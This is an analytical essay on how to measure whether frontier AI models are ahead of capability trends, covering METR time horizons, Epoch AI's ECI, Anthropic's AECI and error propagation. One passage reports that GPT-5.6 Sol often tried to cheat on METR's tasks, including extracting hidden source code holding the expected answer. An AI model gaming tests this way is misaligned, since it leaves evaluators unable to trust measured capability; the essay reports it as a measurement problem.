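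That faster pace now has more support. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. METR published new estimates in January 2026, after revising its tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
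| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimate depends heavily on the time window used to fit the trend. A model whose time horizon is one doubling above the line would be more than six months ahead on the trend fitted to the longest window, and about three months ahead on the trend fitted to the shortest.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope of the line. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher estimates for later ones make the line steeper. The identical figures in the top row are weaker evidence of a stable trend than they appear, because METR reused its old scores for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

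Other errors barely affect the slope. If METR's contractors are slower than typical professionals, for example, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, which moves the line up without tilting it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several such errors in the human times. Some moved the horizons by a factor of more than two, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. One possible error it did not test is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the times for those tasks too short and could change the doubling time.

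Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks. Frontier models crossed most of that range between early 2023 and late 2024, so the task-length scale may account for some of the fast growth in those years.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, describes the recent pace as a doubling about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, but predicts a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies got fast gains by rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, companies can't keep multiplying its computing power so quickly.

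The next frontier model showed no sign of a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the frontier would have reached twelve hours in the summer of 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached it in February. In January, Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she considered that much too low. But the twelve-hour estimate is very uncertain. Commenters on the post pointed out that at an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6 lies almost on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, so some of the jump at 50% may be noise.

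### Four curves with the same past

A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart means that time horizons grow exponentially. If the line bends upwards, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if it flattens, growth is levelling off. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tests how well one can distinguish these three trajectories using the data.

The analysis goes back to the results on individual tasks and, like the ECI, uses item response theory to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A task's difficulty depends partly on how long it takes people, but two tasks that take equally long can differ in difficulty. The analysis then constrains the models' ability to follow one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic curve that accelerates, a power law that can bend either way, or an S-shaped curve that levels off.

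All four curves fit the data about equally well, but they diverge quickly after the last model in the data, GPT-5.2 from December 2025. With the straight line, horizons double every 4.3 months, close to METR's own recent estimate, and reach one month of human work in September 2028, on average. The power law reaches that horizon in January 2028 and the quadratic curve in November 2027, while the S-shaped curve almost never reaches it.

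All four curves are consistent with the same past results, but they can give very different leads for an unreleased model. Suppose that at the start of January 2026, a developer had announced a model with a one-month time horizon. It would have been 32 months ahead of trend on the straight line, 24 months ahead on the power law, and 22 months ahead on the quadratic curve. On the S-shaped curve, its lead in months would usually have been undefined, because the trend would never reach its score.

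As with the units of the scale, the shape of the curve hardly matters for scores that the frontier has already passed. For a model above the frontier, the shape also has little effect on the score gap, because the four curves give roughly the same value for today's frontier. It matters more for the lead in months, which depends on how the curve continues beyond today.

The same thing happens with smaller leads. The invented model scored 156 when the trend was at 150 and rising one point a month, which put it six months ahead. If the pace instead grows by 10% every month, the trend catches up in less than five months. If the pace shrinks by 10% every month, catching up takes nine and a half months, and if it shrinks by 20%, the trend levels off below 155 and never reaches 156.

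A longer history can rule out some curves, but it did not do so clearly in this analysis. A commenter on the analysis objected that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. When the older models were added, the four curves still fitted about equally well. None of them fitted the visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, well. A line with a breakpoint might have fitted better, but the analysis did not include one.

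### Is progress levelling off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani made the strongest claim that the trend is flattening, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. A sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then levels off. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing.

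The sigmoid fitted much better than METR's exponential curve by Ge and colleagues' measure, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. However, they measured errors in minutes, so a 30-minute miss on GPT-5 counts far more than a three-minute miss on GPT-4, even though the second is much larger relative to GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

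A general reason to distrust sigmoid fits, according to METR, is that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential curve, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

New results have since ruled out the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid is at half its final height at the inflection point. The longest horizon METR had measured by June 2025 was o3's, at about an hour and a half, so the curve implied a ceiling of a little over three hours. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and scored nearly five hours, though its error bars included the ceiling. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours, well above the ceiling.

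Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful version, in which a model's horizon is the base model's ability multiplied by the boost from reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid. They estimated that base models were already levelling off by the end of 2024 and that reasoning would pass its inflection point in June 2026. Growth can look exponential for years if a new technology starts improving rapidly just as an old one levels off. The forecast matched METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened, so the February results could not test it.

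Later results don't show the predicted plateau. In November, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. The record ECI score rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, about twice the pace of the earlier trend, though part of that rise may come from Epoch AI's change of scoring method.

The two-part model predicts a plateau only if there are no new breakthroughs, and there may have been one. But an analyst placing a new AI model on a trend line can't know in advance whether another breakthrough is coming, so the two-part model gives little help in choosing a curve. A straight line is a reasonable default for short leads, as long as the analyst also shows how the answer changes if the line bends.

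## Turning a score gap into months, with its uncertainty

The formula for a lead on a straight trend line is a special case of one that works for any trend that keeps rising. Write f(t) for the height of the trend at date t. If a model dated t₀ scores s, and the trend reaches s at date t₁, then

lead = t₁ − t₀, where f(t₁) = s.

For a straight line that gains b points a year, this is the score gap divided by the slope:

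lead in years = (s − f(t₀)) ÷ b.

Time horizons need another version because their trend grows by doubling. Say the trend stands at h hours on the model's date and doubles every D days, and the model has a horizon of H hours. The trend needs log₂(H ÷ h) doublings to get from h to H, so

lead in days = D × log₂(H ÷ h).

If a model has a 20-hour horizon when the trend is at 5 hours, it is two doublings ahead. At 105 days per doubling, which is close to the recent pace, its lead is 210 days, or about seven months.

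The lead depends only on the ratio of H to h, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out. But overstating only the newest model's horizon by a factor of two adds 105 days to the lead, whether the true horizon is 2 hours or 20.

A straight line fitted to a single benchmark's percentage scores would eventually pass 100%. Point Estimate therefore converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which have no upper limit, and fitted its lines to those. The lead in years is the gap in log-odds divided by the yearly rise in log-odds.

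### Moving the model's date

Dating a model d months earlier adds exactly d months to its lead, whatever the slope, because the date at which the trend reaches the model's score, t₁, doesn't depend on when the model appeared. The score gap also grows, because the trend line is lower at the earlier date. If the trend rises 14 points a year, dating a model three months earlier adds 3.5 points to its gap and three months to its lead.

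The choice of release date can decide whether a model is ahead of trend at all. Point Estimate rebuilt an ECI score for Mythos Preview from published benchmark results and got 160.35, about one month ahead of trend. But it dated Mythos Preview by its system card and the other models by general availability. Four weeks after the card came out, Mythos Preview was still not generally available. If Anthropic had made it generally available then, the lead would have almost disappeared, and each further month of delay would have put the model another month behind.

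Point Estimate raised this objection to its own result, and noted that OpenAI had likewise announced o3's scores months before releasing the model. Dating every model by its first public announcement, as Kwa and colleagues did, would remove this mismatch.

### Looking up a date and extrapolating to one

For a model below the frontier, an analyst can skip the trend line and look up when the frontier first reached the same score. GPT-5 set a record of 150 ECI points in August 2025, so a model that scores 150 in June 2026 is ten months behind.

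As with the size of an ECI point, the units of the score don't affect this date. If F(t) is the record at date t and g is any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order, then g(F(t)) is at least g(s) exactly when F(t) is at least s, so the record first reaches s on the same date on both scales.

When a new model is above the frontier, no past date matches its score, so the estimate of its lead depends on the scale used to extend the trend. For example, the frontier's time horizon might have been one hour a year ago, two hours six months ago and four hours today, while a new model's is eight hours. On a logarithmic scale, the frontier has doubled every six months, so the new model is six months ahead. On a linear scale, the frontier rose by two hours in the last six months and would take a year to rise by four more at that pace, so the same model is twelve months ahead. A model with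 a two-hour horizon would be six months behind on either scale, because the frontier reached two hours six months ago.

Comparing a weaker model with a fitted line instead of the actual record makes the result depend somewhat on the scale again, because rescaling the scores changes the fit. The effect is usually small where there are data on both sides of the score, but there are no data to constrain the line beyond the last point.

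The logarithmic scale has the better record for time horizons, but the trend may not stay straight on it. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) accepted that there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI as general as a person would have no limit on the length of tasks it could do. METR added that one prominent forecasting model is highly sensitive to how this happens, and that there is little data on the question.

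### How the errors combine

Both the gap and the slope are estimates. Suppose the gap is 6 ± 2 points and the slope is 14 ± 3 points a year, where each ± is one standard error. The central estimate is 12 × 6 ÷ 14, or 5.1 months. When the two errors are independent and fairly small, their relative sizes add like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

(error of lead ÷ lead)² ≈ (error of gap ÷ gap)² + (error of slope ÷ slope)².

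The gap has a relative error of 33% and the slope 21%, which combine to about 40%. Forty per cent of 5.1 months is two months, so the lead is roughly 5 ± 2 months.

The uncertainty is less even than "± 2" implies. Because the slope is in the denominator, lowering it from 14 to 11 lengthens the lead by 1.4 months, to 6.5, while raising it to 17 shortens the lead by only 0.9 months, to 4.2. If both errors are normally distributed, the 90% interval for the lead runs from 2.2 to 9.5 months, about three months below the central estimate and more than four above it.

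In this example, the error in the gap alone would make the lead uncertain by 1.7 months, compared with 1.1 months from the error in the slope alone. Better tests of the new model would therefore help more than a longer history of older models. For a model far above the line, with a gap of 20 ± 2 points for example, the relative error of the gap falls to 10% and the slope becomes the main source of uncertainty.

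This problem gets worse as the trend line flattens. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, leading models had made almost no progress for nearly a year when Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Point Estimate put that score ten months ahead of trend, the longest lead it found on any benchmark, and attributed the size of the lead to the plateau. OpenAI had also found at least 16% of the problems invalid, which made the score suspect, since a fair one might not go much above 84%. If a slope could plausibly be zero, the interval has no upper limit, because a flat line never reaches the model's score.

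#### When the two errors are linked

The formula above also assumes that errors in the gap and the slope are independent, but they are usually correlated. A least-squares line always passes through the average date and average score of its data, so a steeper line pivots around that point and is higher at the new model's date. This shrinks the gap, and the smaller gap and steeper slope both shorten the lead.

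The effect is easy to calculate. Call the average date m and the average score a. The height of the line at the model's date is a + b(t₀ − m), and putting this into the formula for a straight line gives

lead = (s − a) ÷ b − (t₀ − m).

An error in the slope therefore affects the whole rise from the average score to the new model's score, not just the last few points above the line. If the average date is six months before the new model, a slope of 14 points a year has raised the line by 7 points since then, so the model, which is 6 points above the line, is 13 points above the average score. A slope of 11 now gives a lead of 8.2 months and a slope of 17 gives 3.2, compared with 6.5 and 4.2 when the gap stayed fixed. If the ± 2 points cover only the error in the model's own score, the error in the lead rises from two months to about three.

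Resampling automatically accounts for the link between the slope and the gap, because each estimate of the lead uses the slope and gap from the same fitted line. An analyst draws a random sample from the past models, refits the line, calculates the new lead, and repeats this many times. Point Estimate did this for each cyber benchmark and, in every round, took the median lead across the benchmarks.

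Resampling the models on a chart doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. When Point Estimate replaced SWE-bench Verified with the harder SWE-bench Pro and added a few missing benchmarks, its ECI estimate for Mythos Preview rose from 160.35 to 161.5, and the model's estimated lead grew from one month to two.

### Mythos Preview on the combined cyber score

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in cyber capability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. For GPT-5.5, it estimates three months, with an interval of 1 to 5. The Mythos Preview interval extends four months below the estimate and six above it, as we would expect when dividing a score gap by an uncertain slope.

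The intervals overlap between three and five months, but this is weak evidence that the two models are equally far ahead. Both leads are calculated from the same trend line. If that line is too steep, both leads are too short, but Mythos Preview still has the higher score. Epoch AI was confident that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and that comparison doesn't require converting scores into months.

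A month earlier, Point Estimate had pooled the cyber benchmarks then available and estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Its 90th percentile for Mythos Preview was 2.6 months, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Each interval describes the uncertainty around one set of test results, and the results changed a great deal between early May and June.

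#### Two checkpoints under one name

Part of the change came from the model itself. Outsiders tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are versions saved at different points in its training. Epoch AI calls them "early" and "April", and Anthropic's partners received the April one.

AISI tested both Mythos Preview checkpoints on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. The earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the harder Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, so people who thought it was level with Mythos Preview were right about the earlier checkpoint.

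Point Estimate had only the older results, and its chart dated them by the April system card. That pairs an early version's score with a later version's date, which makes the lead too short. METR was already testing an early version in March, so using the correct date might add about a month to the lead. This explains only a small part of the difference from Epoch AI's seven months.

#### Scores near the ceiling

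The tests changed too. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated. By June, Epoch AI could add ExploitBench, which has 41 weaknesses in the JavaScript engine V8, and ExploitGym, which has 898 weaknesses in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. Much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from these two, along with AISI's cyber ranges and a set of smart contracts that the model exploited without failure.

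A benchmark's ceiling can be well below 100% if some of its problems are impossible. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 security weaknesses allow the kind of attack it asks for, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that succeeds on 300 of them then gets 51% instead of 33%. Epoch AI found that its results hardly changed with any ceiling from 50% upwards.

The choice of ceiling can matter much more when models score close to it. On CyberGym, where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% and 81.8%, Epoch AI set the ceiling at 95% because about 5% of the descriptions were too vague. The true ceiling may be lower, since the prompt doesn't make clear that the model must use the weakness it was given, and a crash caused any other way doesn't count. With a ceiling of 95%, the rescaled scores are 87.5% and 86.1%, a difference of 0.12 in log-odds. With a ceiling of 85%,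 they would be 97.8% and 96.2%, a difference of 0.54. The gap in capability, and any lead calculated from it, would be four and a half times as large.

Point Estimate treated the on-trend CyberGym result as its strongest evidence against a large jump. The unclear prompt weakens that evidence, so Epoch AI's June estimate is probably closer to the truth. That estimate may even be slightly low, because it leaves out the three successes on Cooling Tower. Epoch AI could not include them because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed.

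The seven-month estimate does not cover discovering weaknesses in source code, because Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for that and so had no score gap to convert into months. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported a sharp rise in discoveries, but they were also spending far more on searching for them.

#### An upper limit that the tests cannot supply

Saturation widens the interval mostly at the top, and AISI's separate measure of cyber time horizons is an extreme case. In February, AISI estimated that the task length at which frontier models succeed 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A model two doublings above the trend would therefore be 9.4 months ahead, with a range of 8.2 to 10 months depending on which model is left out.

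The horizon itself is far less certain. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the results can't show at what task length it would start to fail. In these tests, AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

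### Mythos Preview's time horizon

METR ran into the same problem in March, when it tested an early version of Mythos Preview on its software tasks. The result was at the 16-hour limit above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* cites METR's statement, which gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR said the measurement was not robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

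The upper end of the interval is 6.5 times the lower end, or 2.7 doublings. At 105 days per doubling, the measurement error alone spans 283 days, or more than nine months. Using METR's own doubling times, it spans about eight months at the pace since 2024 (89 days per doubling) and nearly a year at the pace since 2023 (131 days). The 131-day estimate has its own 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

To convert the horizon into a lead, an analyst also has to decide where the trend line sits. One simple choice is a line through Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview was announced and had a horizon of almost exactly 12 hours. A horizon of 16 hours is 0.4 doublings longer, which takes about a month and a half on the trend. Since two months had passed, Mythos Preview would be slightly behind this line. Across the interval for its horizon, it could be anywhere from nearly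 four months behind to five and a half months ahead. That range is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon.

#### What the choice of analysis is worth in months

In March, when Opus 4.6 was the strongest model on the chart, METR (2026) recalculated its results under several other reasonable assumptions. Here are the effects on recent models' 50% horizons, with the change in lead at 105 days per doubling:

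| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of two either way | 3.5 months either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2 months shorter |
| Private tasks only, for Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | 2.5 months shorter |
| Errors in the human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | About 2 months shorter, possibly 0–4.6 |

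These effects overlap, so they should not be added together. Most are much smaller for older models, so they don't cancel out when an analyst compares a new model with the trend. For example, METR found that errors in the task times made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The longest tasks in any noisy set tend to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, and only the strongest models' horizons depend on those tasks.

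At this end of the scale, the success curve can give a model a shorter horizon even when its performance improves. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, which would reduce its estimated lead by about six weeks. This happened because the model's few actual failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length.

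Most of these corrections would lower the horizon of a model like Mythos Preview, but the shortage of long tasks can make the measured horizon much too low. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* avoids this problem by estimating the horizon from Anthropic's own capability score. It fits a line relating that score to the logarithm of METR's horizon for earlier models, and predicts 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. Measured from Opus 4.6, that would put the model about four months ahead. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so its test could not have confirmed the prediction. The predicted 80% horizon, 5.5 hours, is well within the range METR can measure, so it would be a better basis for comparison.

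Scoring rules can matter even more than the supply of tasks. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure and gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

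An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is about four and a half doublings. At 105 days per doubling, the choice of marking rule changes the estimated lead by almost 16 months. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Because that conclusion relies partly on the trend, an analyst can't use it as independent evidence that the model was on trend.

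## How the slope and the comparison model change the answer

Anthropic scored Mythos Preview on the AECI, its internal version of the ECI. The model's estimated lead based on that same score was anywhere from about one month to six and a half months, depending on the slope, the baseline and the date.

### One score against Anthropic's own trend

The most straightforward estimate comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model it announced nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the eight Claude models that had advanced its own frontier, ending with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It left Mythos Preview out of the fit and published both the slope and the model's distance from the line. The line rises 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, so the model is 12 × 5.8 ÷ 13.6, or 5.1, months ahead of the line.

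In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic let the trend line change slope. With the change at Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the later slope was 28.8 points a year, and at that pace a gain of 5.8 points takes only 2.4 months. But Mythos Preview's own score is a large part of the reason that slope is so steep, and the steeper line passes close to the model, so Mythos Preview is barely ahead of it. The 2.4 months are therefore an estimate of how quickly Anthropic could gain another 5.8 points if it kept up its new pace.

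Other analysts compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 alone. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's chart. At the earlier slope of 15.7 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take about six months, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also found about six months of progress in two. Subtracting the two months that passed gives a lead of four months. This is a month less than the lead over the fitted line because Opus 4.6 was itself about a point above that line.

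The two slopes, 15.7 and 13.6, describe Anthropic's progress up to Opus 4.6. They probably differ because of a mistake that *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* pointed out. Epoch AI sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points, but in its first chart Anthropic gave that value to the stronger October 2024 version, which has nearly the same name. If Anthropic kept Epoch AI's other anchor, GPT-5 at 150, it stretched the scale by spreading a smaller difference in capability over the same 20 points.

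Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* read about 152 and 159 off the new chart, so the gap shrank from 8 points to 7. At 13.6 points a year, that is still about six months. Stretching the scale doesn't change the answer as long as the gap and the slope come from the same chart. The 2.4-month figure instead divides a 5.8-point gap from the corrected chart by a slope of 28.8 points a year from the original one. On a common scale, it would be about 2.8 months.

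The lead also depends on which date is used for the model. It is 6.5 months using 24 February, when Anthropic first used the model internally, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card. There is also an argument for a later date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have announced Mythos Preview at an earlier stage of development than its other models, because it had no general release to prepare for. Todd mentions that a full release might have taken another month, which would reduce the lead to about four months.

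| Comparison | Score gap (points) | Slope (points a year) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trend up to Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 13.6 | 5.1 months ahead |
| Same trend, with the model dated 24 February | 7.4 | 13.6 | 6.5 months ahead |
| Same trend, with the model dated a month after its announcement | 4.7 | 13.6 | 4.1 months ahead |
| Same 5.8 points, at the slope since Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 28.8 | 2.4 months |
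| Opus 4.6 alone, original chart | about 8* | 15.7 | 6 months of progress in 2, or 4 months ahead |
| Opus 4.6 alone, corrected chart | about 7* | 13.6 | 6 months of progress in 2, or 4 months ahead |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 4.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 months ahead |

*An analyst read the scores off a chart. An error of half a point in each score could change the gap by a whole point, which is equivalent to three or four weeks.

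The last row uses scores from the Opus 4.8 system card, where Anthropic reported 158.3 for Mythos Preview and 154.1 for Opus 4.7, a gap of 4.2 points. Anthropic based these scores on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. The Opus 4.7 card implies a gap of 4.5 points between the same two models, so using fewer evaluations changed the lead by only about a week.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic calculated a slope ratio rather than a lead in months, because the threshold in its safety policy is a doubling of the pace of progress. The ratio measures how much faster its models were improving.

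Anthropic took each model's highest AECI score at any thinking or effort setting and dropped models that did not beat all of Anthropic's earlier models. It then fitted a line to the scores on each side of a breakpoint and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the slope goes from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it goes from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The third ratio is between these two. The slopes before the breakpoint are almost identical, so nearly all of the difference between the ratios comes from the slopes after it.

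Two models came after Opus 4.5, spread over more than four months, so a line fitted to both is a compromise between them. Only Mythos Preview came after Opus 4.6. If the second line must start where the first ends, as in Epoch AI's breakpoint analysis, it can pass exactly through Mythos Preview, and that model's score and date alone then determine the later slope.

That makes the larger ratio sensitive to small changes in Mythos Preview's score and announcement date. If the score were one point too high, the slope since Opus 4.6 would be too steep by about 6 points a year, compared with about 2 points a year for the slope since Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had announced the same model two weeks earlier, the ratio would have risen from 4.3 to about 5.6. If it had announced the model two weeks later, the ratio would have fallen to about 3.5. The lead would have changed by only half a month either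 way. The lead depends on a slope fitted to eight models, while this ratio depends on a single two-month interval.

A ratio of 1.86 is just below the doubling in Anthropic's policy, and 4.28 is far above it. Whether progress appears to have more than doubled therefore depends on the choice of breakpoint.

Anthropic also tested the method by removing groups of benchmarks or models, and the ratio stayed fairly stable. Every new model might look like a break in the trend on the day it comes out, when there are no later scores to compare it with. To check for this, Anthropic recalculated the whole index for each past release date from the data available then. The system card doesn't give the results of this second test. Anthropic warns in the card that Mythos Preview's error bars are large and that future models may not continue the steeper trend.

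### Why "over eight months" and not six

The title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* comes from multiplying the two months since Opus 4.6 by the ratio of 4.28, which gives 8.6 months. The same post got six months from the scores on the chart. Both methods divide the points gained by the earlier slope, because

months passed × (later slope ÷ earlier slope) = 12 × points gained ÷ earlier slope,

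with both slopes in points a year. They disagree about how many points Anthropic gained. At 67.4 points a year, two months bring a gain of about 11 points, while the chart shows about 8.

The chart readings, which the post suggests might be wrong, are unlikely to be off by three points. Readings from the original and corrected charts agree to within about half a point after adjusting for the stretched scale.

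Part of the difference probably comes from the starting point. The steep second line starts at the trend's value on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 scored above the trend. Two months later, Mythos Preview was 5.1 months ahead of the trend line. Measured from the line rather than from Opus 4.6, progress was therefore just over seven months. About a month and a half of the difference is still unexplained. Anthropic may have revised scores between the two system cards, or plotted Mythos Preview at a date before 7 April.

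Six months is the safer figure, since it comes directly from two models' scores. Neither figure measures a lead, because both include the two months in which the trend was also rising.

### The same score against the whole industry

Ramez Naam saw no acceleration once he included other companies' models. To make that comparison, he had to convert AECI scores to the public ECI scale. Todd puts the converted score at about 161 and describes it as on trend.

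Mythos Preview is on trend in one chart and far above it in the other. Most of the difference comes from comparing it with the industry instead of with earlier Claude models. Todd attributed the difference to the two indices, and guessed that the AECI contained more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. But a commenter on the post pointed out that both charts use the same AECI data. In that case, different benchmarks can't explain the difference.

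The table uses Epoch AI's public scores to show how far the earlier Claude models were behind a straight line through the thirteen record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026.

| Model | Date | ECI score | Industry trend on that date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | 3.7 months behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | 1.8 months behind |
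| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | about 161 (converted) | 159.5 | about 1 month ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | 3.3 months behind |

Two of the models used to fit that line came out after Mythos Preview. A line fitted to the eleven records that existed in early April is slightly lower and less steep, and puts Mythos Preview two months ahead. Point Estimate's rebuilt score also gave a lead of one to two months.

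#### Errors in the conversion

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a possible error in Naam's chart. Naam apparently had a Claude Opus model do the conversion, and most of the scores matched their public values, but the one for the older Claude 3 Opus did not. Todd had heard that Mythos Preview's score of 161 was probably slightly too high, because Naam had not fully corrected for the mix-up over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A lower score would put the model even closer to the industry trend.

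These errors seem to be small. The Opus 4.8 card allows a rough check, because Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 have printed scores on both indices. Opus 4.7 scores 154.1 on the AECI and 155.9 on the ECI, and Opus 4.8 scores 155.5 and 157.7. Adding the average difference of 2.0 points to Mythos Preview's AECI score of 158.3 gives an ECI score of 160.3. A linear conversion that fits both models exactly gives 161.3. Two models are very few for a conversion, but both results are close to Naam's figure and to Point Estimate's 160.35. A one-point error in the score would change the lead by less than a month.

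#### Which baseline to use

Ryan Greenblatt had more basic doubts about Naam's comparison. TheZvi thought it was probably meaningful, but preferred to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. Those models did poorly on the ECI relative to their rivals, and TheZvi expected Mythos Preview to share the weaknesses that caused this. If it still scored as well as OpenAI's models, Anthropic had improved by more than the industry chart shows.

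That argument works best if Claude models had always been behind by about the same amount. In Epoch AI's scores, Opus 4.6 was only half as far behind as Opus 4.5, so Anthropic was catching up before Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 was more than three months behind again, which suggests that ordinary Claude models still had the old weakness. These scores have error bars of about two points either way, so they don't settle the question.

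Comparing the model with earlier Claude models is better for judging whether Anthropic sped up. It is a poor way to measure how far the industry's frontier had moved because, as Todd suggests, Anthropic may have been catching up. A model could be five months ahead of Anthropic's trend but only one or two months ahead of the industry's.

### Opus 4.7 was back on the old line

Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above Anthropic's trend up to Opus 4.6, or a little under a month ahead. Anthropic considered this within the error bars of the trend. The result did not affect the slope ratio, because Anthropic includes only models that advance its frontier, and Mythos Preview had already scored higher.

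If Mythos Preview had never existed, Opus 4.7 would have been the next frontier model after Opus 4.6. Going by the chart, the slope between them is about 13 points a year, so the slope ratio would have been close to 1, with no sign of acceleration. Six weeks after Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 scored 1.4 points higher, a pace of about 12 points a year. This also fits the old trend, though the interval is short and the gain is small.

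Opus 4.7 is therefore evidence against a general speed-up across Anthropic's models that spring. Only Mythos Preview jumped above the trend, and Zvi took this in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* as support for the view that it did so because it was larger.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. Staff had used an early version for only seven weeks when Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, and much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably done before those seven weeks began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggests that Mythos Preview arrived too late to help. If Mythos Preview did speed up research, the effect would appear in later models.

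Opus 4.7 doesn't show that Mythos Preview's score was a fluke either, because a company can improve its usual models at a steady pace and also build one that is well above them.

### Predicting a time horizon from the AECI

Analysts also used capability scores to predict how Mythos Preview would do on METR's tasks. The results on those tasks could strengthen or weaken the evidence for the large jump on the AECI.

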